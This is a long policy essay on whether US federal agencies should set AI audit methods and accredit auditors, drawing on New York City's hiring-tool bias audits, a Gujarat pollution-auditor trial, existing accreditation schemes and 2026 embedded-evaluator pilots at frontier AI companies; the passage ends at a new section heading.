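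In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked the public how to hold those who build and use AI to account. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) was the fullest federal statement on AI audits up to that time. It drew on more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations.

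The number of comments is a poor measure of support for audits. About 47% of the individuals who commented were alarmed that developers were training AI on copyrighted works without consent, which the report largely leaves to other agencies. The comments were also opinions about policy, and nobody had tested competing audit methods, so they are better evidence of what people wanted than of which methods work. Many commenters wanted common criteria so that others could repeat an evaluation and compare its results, according to NTIA's *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024). Some also wanted the government to advise companies on conflicts between disclosure and privacy or security.

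Two of the report's eight recommendations deal directly with audits. One is for federal agencies to work with outside groups on guidelines for how to design audits, what they should cover, what standards to use for evaluation and how to certify auditors. The other is for agencies to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems where needed, in some cases before release. Some agencies already had the power to do this, while others would need new legislation.

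NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", such as those that directly affect physical safety or health. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that he compared this to financial auditing. The comparison is limited because a financial auditor can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, while Goodman describes the evaluation of AI as "still an emerging field" and says its standards need much more work.

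Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the country should hire more AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology. This is an argument against compulsory audits, and it is weaker against voluntary guidelines on method, which could save an auditor from inventing a new procedure for every client.

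The recommendations were not binding. Some built on work that President Biden had assigned to NIST in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST has since partly addressed the recommendations with draft guides on benchmarks and uplift studies, but these cover how to run a test, not how to conduct a whole audit. Congress has not passed a general requirement for independent audits of high-risk AI.

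### The VET AI Act

A Senate bill would require NIST to write common audit guidelines. Its sponsor, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, had called for auditing standards under the slogan "Trust, but Verify", according to his office's *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*. He and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the current version on 31 July 2025.

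The U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would give NIST one year to write voluntary guidelines for "internal" and "external" assurance of AI systems. NIST would have to publish at least one draft for comment, and would have to review the guidelines at least every two years. They would cover privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and governance. They would also suggest how often to assess a system, how to disclose the results and how to record corrections.

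Under one of the more useful provisions, NIST would recommend the minimum information and technical resources that a company should give an evaluator. Without one, the auditor of the hiring software might see only a demonstration and a summary written by the vendor. The vendor could still refuse to hand over more, but the auditor could cite the recommendation when asking, and readers of the audit could compare it with what the auditor received.

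The bill defines independence more strictly than the AI RMF does. An external evaluator could not share owners or employees with the company under review and would have to demonstrate financial independence and relevant expertise. But companies would not have to hire one. Sen. Shelley Moore Capito described the guidelines as useful to "systems that choose to adopt them" in her office's announcement, *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*.

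The bill also keeps the federal preference for private standards. NIST would have to identify relevant consensus standards and align its guidelines with them as far as possible. NIST would therefore contribute most where no private standard exists.

An earlier version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk, but did not become law. The current version went to the same committee the day it was introduced and was still there at the end of August 2026, as LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) shows. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

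### New York City writes a formula

New York City has already tried a compulsory method. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using automated tools to help choose people to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

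The city specified the calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out:

selection rate = applicants the tool advances / applicants it assesses

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

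Federal enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may harm a group, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

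### What went wrong with the method

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the audits. The researchers collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the law did reveal some possible disparities. But the researchers also found that an audit could follow the city's rules and still give a poor picture of bias.

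No impact ratio should exceed 1, because the formula divides by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool advances 50% of group A, 40% of group B, and three of the four applicants in group C. Compared with C, group B has a ratio of 0.4/0.75 = 0.53. An auditor who decides that C is too small to serve as the comparison will divide by A's rate instead, and report 0.8 for B and 1.5 for C.

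The city's formula compares the shares of men and women who score above the median, but employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 110 men and 90 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 28 of them are men, the ratio is 0.06/0.14 = 0.43. The city's formula would still give 0.82, although 0.43 describes who got an interview.

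**Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The example of 100 men and 100 women could also have included 25 applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all instead, the ratio would be 1.04. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with a large disparity or with none.

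Among the audits that disclosed enough to calculate these limits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and about 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool scores people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then publish an audit with little or no data about its own applicants, even if that employer sets a much higher cut-off than the others.

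These faults are largely the city's responsibility. Some auditors broke the rules, for example by omitting the date when the employer first used the tool, which the researchers could not find in 86% of the audits. But the median and the pooling came from the rules themselves, and their wording left auditors room to disagree about the comparison group.

### What went wrong with scope and enforcement

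The law's other large problem was that few employers published an audit, and a better formula would not have helped with that. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, including a few additions from a later survey of the employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

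The remaining employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the tool's score less weight than the interview needs no audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Outsiders cannot check how much weight an employer gives the score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer has broken the law. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

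The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Some employers may also have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Companies have a financial reason to do this, since penalties of $1,500 a day add up to $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

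The city did little to change that calculation. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has ranked them or whether the law covers it. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge.

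The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

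New York City's audit requirement used a flawed method, let employers largely set its scope for themselves, and relied on an agency that rarely checked compliance, so the city's experience doesn't show that compulsory audits must fail. A federal audit guide could correct the method, but only a legislature or a regulator with enough staff could correct the scope and the enforcement.

### Would federal methods make results comparable?

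One argument for a federal role is that a common audit method would help the people who rely on audits. A job applicant, an insurer or a regulator cannot compare two tools if one auditor measures at the median and the other at the interview stage. A common method would also let a second auditor repeat the work and find mistakes.

The objection to a federal agency writing the audit methods is that the science is too immature. If an agency chooses a method now, it may lead every auditor to the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a disagreement between two auditors. New York's median rule, for example, made scoring tools easier to compare, but on a measure that has little to do with who gets the job.

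This objection is much stronger for some parts of an audit than for others. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help a novice make a virus, so requiring a test for that would be premature. But an auditor doesn't need new science to report how many applicants' sex was unknown, which cut-off the employer used, or which version of the software ran. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this kind of information in a standard, machine-readable format. A federal agency could write such reporting rules now and leave the choice of tests open until the evidence improves.

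### Do auditors compete on leniency?

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. If auditors can also choose their own methods, one of them can win business by offering an easier test. Without lying, the auditor can leave out an inconvenient comparison group or suggest using test data because the client has few applicants. NTIA's *Role of Standards* raises a similar concern that competing standards could let companies shop for the one that suits them.

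Audits in New York offer some evidence for this worry but don't prove it. One auditor there declared whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. It passed some tools for which demographic data on most applicants was missing. The auditor may have been lenient, or it may have failed other tools whose owners didn't publish the results. Researchers would need the unpublished audits to tell these explanations apart, which is a good reason to make companies file every audit with an agency.

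A fixed method would limit this kind of competition, but it could also keep a weak test in use. New York passed its law in 2021, held two rounds of public comment on the rules and delayed the start twice. The method was settled before any employer had to use it. Omaar's point about adaptability applies because hiring software can change several times while an agency amends one rule.

OMB's Circular offers a partial answer by telling agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the result to achieve, over prescriptive ones, which state how to achieve it. New York could have required auditors to measure selection rates at the point where the employer decides who goes forward, whatever kind of software makes the ranking. That wording would stay useful longer than the median rule. It would also give auditors more discretion, because they would have to identify the point of decision,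 and a lenient auditor could choose a convenient one. A regulator can't entirely avoid this trade-off, but it can reduce the damage by making auditors explain each choice and by reviewing the rule on a fixed date.

### Can only the government convene everyone?

NIST can bring together developers, employers, auditors and civil rights groups that might not otherwise meet, and anyone can comment on its drafts for free. Private standards bodies can be harder to join. OMB warns that fees and participation rules may keep out small companies and public interest groups.

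Private bodies can also write audit methods. Their work counts as a consensus standard under OMB Circular A-119 only if their process is open and balanced, and ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in the same year as the AI RMF. NIST cannot make companies attend its meetings or share their data. The government's clearest advantage is that it can pay for the work and give the results away.

Critics of a federal role also expect established companies to shape the methods, because these companies can afford to send experts to every meeting. This happened to some extent in New York. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, pregnancy and age. But a large vendor could send the same experts to a private committee, so the objection is not a reason to prefer a private committee to an agency. In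 either case, publishing every comment on a draft, and the reasons for accepting or rejecting it, would help outsiders see who influenced the text.

The risk of political interference is more specific to government. The White House has already ordered NIST to remove certain subjects from the AI RMF. A future administration could tell NIST to delete comparisons between racial groups from an audit guide, or to add a test that embarrasses a company it dislikes. The president cannot edit an ISO standard, though he can tell agencies to stop using it.

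The harm from such an order would depend on whether the method is compulsory. If NIST removed a test from voluntary guidance, auditors could keep using the earlier version and say so in their reports. If a binding rule required the latest version, every audit would have to change. This is a reason for NIST to publish voluntary methods, which a private standards body can then develop into a consensus standard. A regulator that needs a compulsory calculation can try it on real data, then adopt a specific dated version for its own field. In New York, a trial with a few employers and two auditors per tool would probably have revealed the disagreement over comparison groups before anyone had to publish a ratio.

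## Whether a federal agency should accredit auditors

Even a good audit method depends on the auditor. An employer that needs a bias audit of its hiring software usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides which records to hand over. If the auditor reports a bad result, the employer can hire a different one next year. Accreditation addresses only part of this problem, because even a competent auditor is paid by the companies it audits.

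Other industries have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured the effects. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects many of the studies. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues call their evidence selective and incomplete, and it comes mainly from outside AI. But an employer choosing a bias auditor is in much the same position as those car owners.

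### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to change this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories had had to file a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the study hired and paid private firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollutants, and report the readings.

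The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and limited it to 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

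The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
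4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the legal limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The old reports were worst on airborne particles. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors had reported 7% of factories over the limit for particles when the true share was 59%.

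Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system. This bears on accreditation because all these firms held the regulator's certificate throughout, so the certificate had not been enough to make them honest. Higher pay alone does not fully explain the improvement, since doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

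The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They found some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The regulator found the results convincing enough to start changing its rules, according to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the study.

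### How much of this applies to AI

Audits of hiring software involve the same conflict of interest as the audits in Gujarat, and a city could apply most of the Gujarat system to them. It could charge every employer a fixed fee, assign auditors at random from an approved list, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. The second auditor would need only the same applicant records and formula.

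Evaluations of advanced models are harder to repeat than physical measurements. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two red teams can attack the same model for two weeks and find different faults. A disagreement therefore does not show that the first team was careless or dishonest. Re-checks work best for results with a fixed method, such as benchmark scores and selection rates. The developer, which may update the model between the two tests, would also have to keep the exact version that the first team tested.

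Random re-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor who does few audits. If an auditor in Gujarat faked one reading at each of ten factories, a 20% re-check rate gave an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator of the most advanced AI models might complete only two assessments a year, and at the same rate the chance of a re-check on at least one would be 36% (1 − 0.8²). An agency would do better to re-check part of every assessment. Random assignment of auditors would also achieve less, because only a few organisations can do the work and the developers already know all of them.

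Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity. Duflo and colleagues presume that factories reduced pollution because they knew the regulator would receive more reliable reports. No federal agency has a general power to act when an audit finds problems with an AI model, so more honest audits might inform customers without changing what developers do.

### Four American models

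The federal government already relies on private assessors in several fields. NIST's NVLAP programme accredits testing and calibration laboratories. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers the security of cloud services that agencies buy, and the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the security of contractors that handle sensitive defence information. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company.

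| | Who writes the criteria | Who approves the assessors | Who chooses and pays them | Who checks their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLAP | Mainly international standards for laboratories, with rules for each field | NIST | The laboratory's customer | NIST, through site visits and trial tests |
| FedRAMP | The programme, using NIST's security controls | A private accreditation body, with the programme's recognition | Usually the cloud company | Federal officials who review the assessment before authorising the service |
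| CMMC | The Pentagon, using NIST's security requirements | A private accreditation body under a Pentagon agreement | The contractor | The accreditation body and the Pentagon's own assessors |
| PCAOB | The board, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The board, which registers audit firms | The audited company | The board's inspectors |

In all four, the examined company or its supplier normally chooses and pays the assessor, as is common in the United States. Raji and colleagues surveyed six schemes with private third-party auditors, some overlapping with these four, covering everything from organic food to children's products. The examined company chose and paid the auditor in every one. All six required some form of accreditation, but only two made auditors rotate. Federal agencies therefore usually accept the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial removed,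 and try to control it by supervising the assessors.

NVLAP would suit narrow, repeatable tests of AI. NIST might not need a new law to offer them, because it can open a new NVLAP programme at the request of an agency or an industry. An accreditation body can test a laboratory by giving it an item whose properties the body already knows and checking the laboratory's results. For AI, NIST could send laboratories a hiring model that it had secretly altered to mark down applicants from one postcode, and see which laboratories found the fault. Passing would show that a laboratory can find that kind of fault, but not that it can judge how a company makes safety decisions.

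Under FedRAMP, a private assessor tests a cloud service and reports the results, and a federal official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A lenient assessor can mislead the official but cannot approve the service.

The main worries about CMMC are cost and capacity. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that a third-party certification at the middle of its three levels would cost a small company about $105,000 over a three-year cycle, and that about 76,000 companies would eventually need one. A bank could easily pay about that much for an AI audit, but a start-up with ten employees might stop selling to customers that required one.

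The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does the most to check finished work. Its inspectors select completed audits and read the files. They found that firms had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these were registered firms in an old profession with detailed rules, and AI auditors have neither the rules nor the experience.

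The inspections seem to help. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better work than those the board was not allowed to inspect, and another in which inspections led weaker firms to leave the market. But complying with the wider law's financial reporting requirements cost public companies an average of $2.2 million each, according to one study. The board also keeps some of its criticism of a firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but until they do, their clients and those clients' investors don't know about them.

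### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose a board modelled partly on the PCAOB, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could also require auditors to rotate, discipline those who break the rules and bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They also see benefits in having a regulator or accreditor choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, citing the Gujarat trial.

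Some prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence. Demand for AI audits is likely to grow, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service. The evidence that licences improve quality is also mixed. Several studies found that changing licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality, and stricter rules for dentists did not improve average results for patients.

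The proposal also includes a register of audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted people. If auditors had to file every result, an employer in New York could not hide an unfavorable bias audit. It could still change auditors, but the register would show the change.

### Competing private verifiers

Another proposal would rely more on the market. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described a version of it in their 2019 paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the outcomes and license private verifiers to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a verifier, and the verifiers would compete on price and on the quality of their methods. A verifier could adopt a better test without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

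The verifiers might also compete on leniency, as with the car inspectors. Supporters of licensing reply that the government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but false reports were still common, so an agency would have to actively look for leniency.

An accrediting agency could not rely on accidents to reveal which verifiers were lenient. Suppose a strict and a lenient verifier each have 20 clients. Each of the strict verifier's clients has a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, and each of the lenient verifier's clients has a 2% chance. Over five years, the strict verifier has a 63% chance of at least one accident among its clients, and the lenient one has a 13% chance of none. An agency that judged them by their accident records could punish the wrong one. It would learn more by repeating some of their tests.

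### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, deal with audits of the most advanced developers. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit can support:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
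- At level 2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole organisation.
- Levels 3 and 4 leave progressively less to trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 cannot be achieved with current technology and organisation. A customer who reads that an audit was at level 1 would know that the company could have misled the auditor.

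The paper calls for the evaluation community to set up an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities. An expert in stealing model weights, for example, would not automatically qualify to assess how a model affects vulnerable users. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Companies would have to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and people moving between the two would face a waiting period. The paper does not settle who should pay auditors, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

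### Separating the standard-setter from the verifier

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to the government's own tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would designate some federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres are private nonprofit or university organisations that work mainly for the government. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

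The centres depend on government money. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors them, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its own sponsor. The proposal gives developers little influence over the assessor, but it makes the assessor only partly independent of the NSA, whose judgement the assessor is supposed to check. A centre could contradict the NSA more safely if another department, such as Commerce, held the contract for this work.

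The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that another assessor would take extra time and resources. The order's 30-day limit already leaves little time. The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, since the order has none.

### What assessors can do inside AI companies now

Leading developers have meanwhile begun to give outside assessors access on terms the two sides negotiate. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger third-party assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they examine.

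OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research published detailed terms of its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms of METR's access to Anthropic and quotes the company.

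| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training records, test results and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
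| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
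| Can the assessor discuss the redactions? | Yes, and say whether they are justified | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they affect the conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

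Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could keep an engineer's accurate warning out of the report.

OpenAI's protocol also provides for waiting periods before publication. These leave time to fix a flaw, but a hospital that has to choose a model before the report is published can't use its findings.

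In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says much the same about its own pilot. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's work looked like a contract job, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. According to a press report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an accreditation body would want to know about such an approach.

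### Redactions in practice

METR's first months of work inside AI companies show how much the terms matter. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in its October announcement. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster.

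That reason is plausible, and a secret training method could be both valuable and dangerous. METR was also free to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot check whether one would.

A federal accreditor could help here without publishing secrets. PCAOB inspectors read the confidential files behind an audit and judge whether the evidence supports the opinion. A similar inspector could read METR's unredacted report in a secure room, question both sides, and state publicly whether the evidence was adequate and the redactions were reasonable. If the inspector faced strict penalties for leaks and a temporary ban on working for a competitor afterwards, Anthropic could hardly object that the inspector would pass its methods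 to a competitor.

### Are there enough experts?

A new accreditor would need people who understand advanced models well enough to judge others' tests. It might hire them from the few organisations that do the testing, which would reduce the number of audits for the sake of better supervision. The teams from METR and Apollo Research have six people each, and CAISI has a small budget.

Supporters of federal accreditation have partial answers to concerns about expertise and consistency. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work they can't do themselves. The research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists already have staff with experience in AI and security. Training can also help. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.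 A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

The shortage is less serious for ordinary products. Checking a bias audit requires knowledge of statistics and some employment law, and many more people have that knowledge than know how to test a model for hidden goals. An agency could therefore start by accrediting auditors of hiring and lending software.

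### Would accreditation create false confidence?

A customer may take "accredited auditor" to mean "safe model", and a vendor's sales staff have little reason to correct the mistake. The problem gets worse if the audit ends in a simple pass.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, had persuaded it. A pass-or-fail verdict could not have shown both that METR accepted the conclusion and that Anthropic's evidence for it was weak.

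An accreditor could require auditors to report the conclusion and the quality of the evidence separately, as METR did, and to state the assurance level. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true, for example after a major update. These rules would not prevent misleading advertisements, but they would give a customer's lawyer something to cite when challenging one.

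### Barriers to newcomers

Accreditation costs money and favours organisations with compliance departments. Anthropic's evaluators already include Accenture, a large consulting firm that could afford accreditation more easily than a university group could. A law that recognised only accredited auditors might exclude the people who are best at finding unwelcome facts.

Raji and colleagues note that NIST's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. No accreditor had approved the outside researchers, and a stricter system might have dismissed their work as unofficial.

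An agency can avoid most of this damage by requiring accreditation only for audits with legal consequences or privileged access to a company's secrets. Anyone should remain free to test a public product, but people who do so need some protection. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

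### Who might capture the accreditor?

AI experts form a small community, so auditors and developers often know each other well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the October agreement that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

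METR's blunt review in May counts against the idea that these ties have silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns, from an evaluator's perspective, that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

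The accreditor could develop the same ties. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all obvious candidates for accreditation. Their experience is valuable, but they should not be the only ones to decide what an auditor has to prove.

A federal accreditor could also come under political pressure. An administration that disliked an evaluator could delay its accreditation or find a reason to withdraw it. A separate board would offer only limited protection. The SEC, for example, appoints the members of the PCAOB and has replaced its chair after a change of president. Fixed terms, written reasons for every refusal and a right of appeal to a court would make interference harder to hide.

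An accreditor funded by fees from auditors would lose income whenever it removed one. Congress could instead fund both the accreditor and the re-checks with a levy on AI developers, based on their revenue. This would copy the central pool in Gujarat, where no factory could save money by choosing a more lenient auditor.

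## Whether a federal agency should approve models before release

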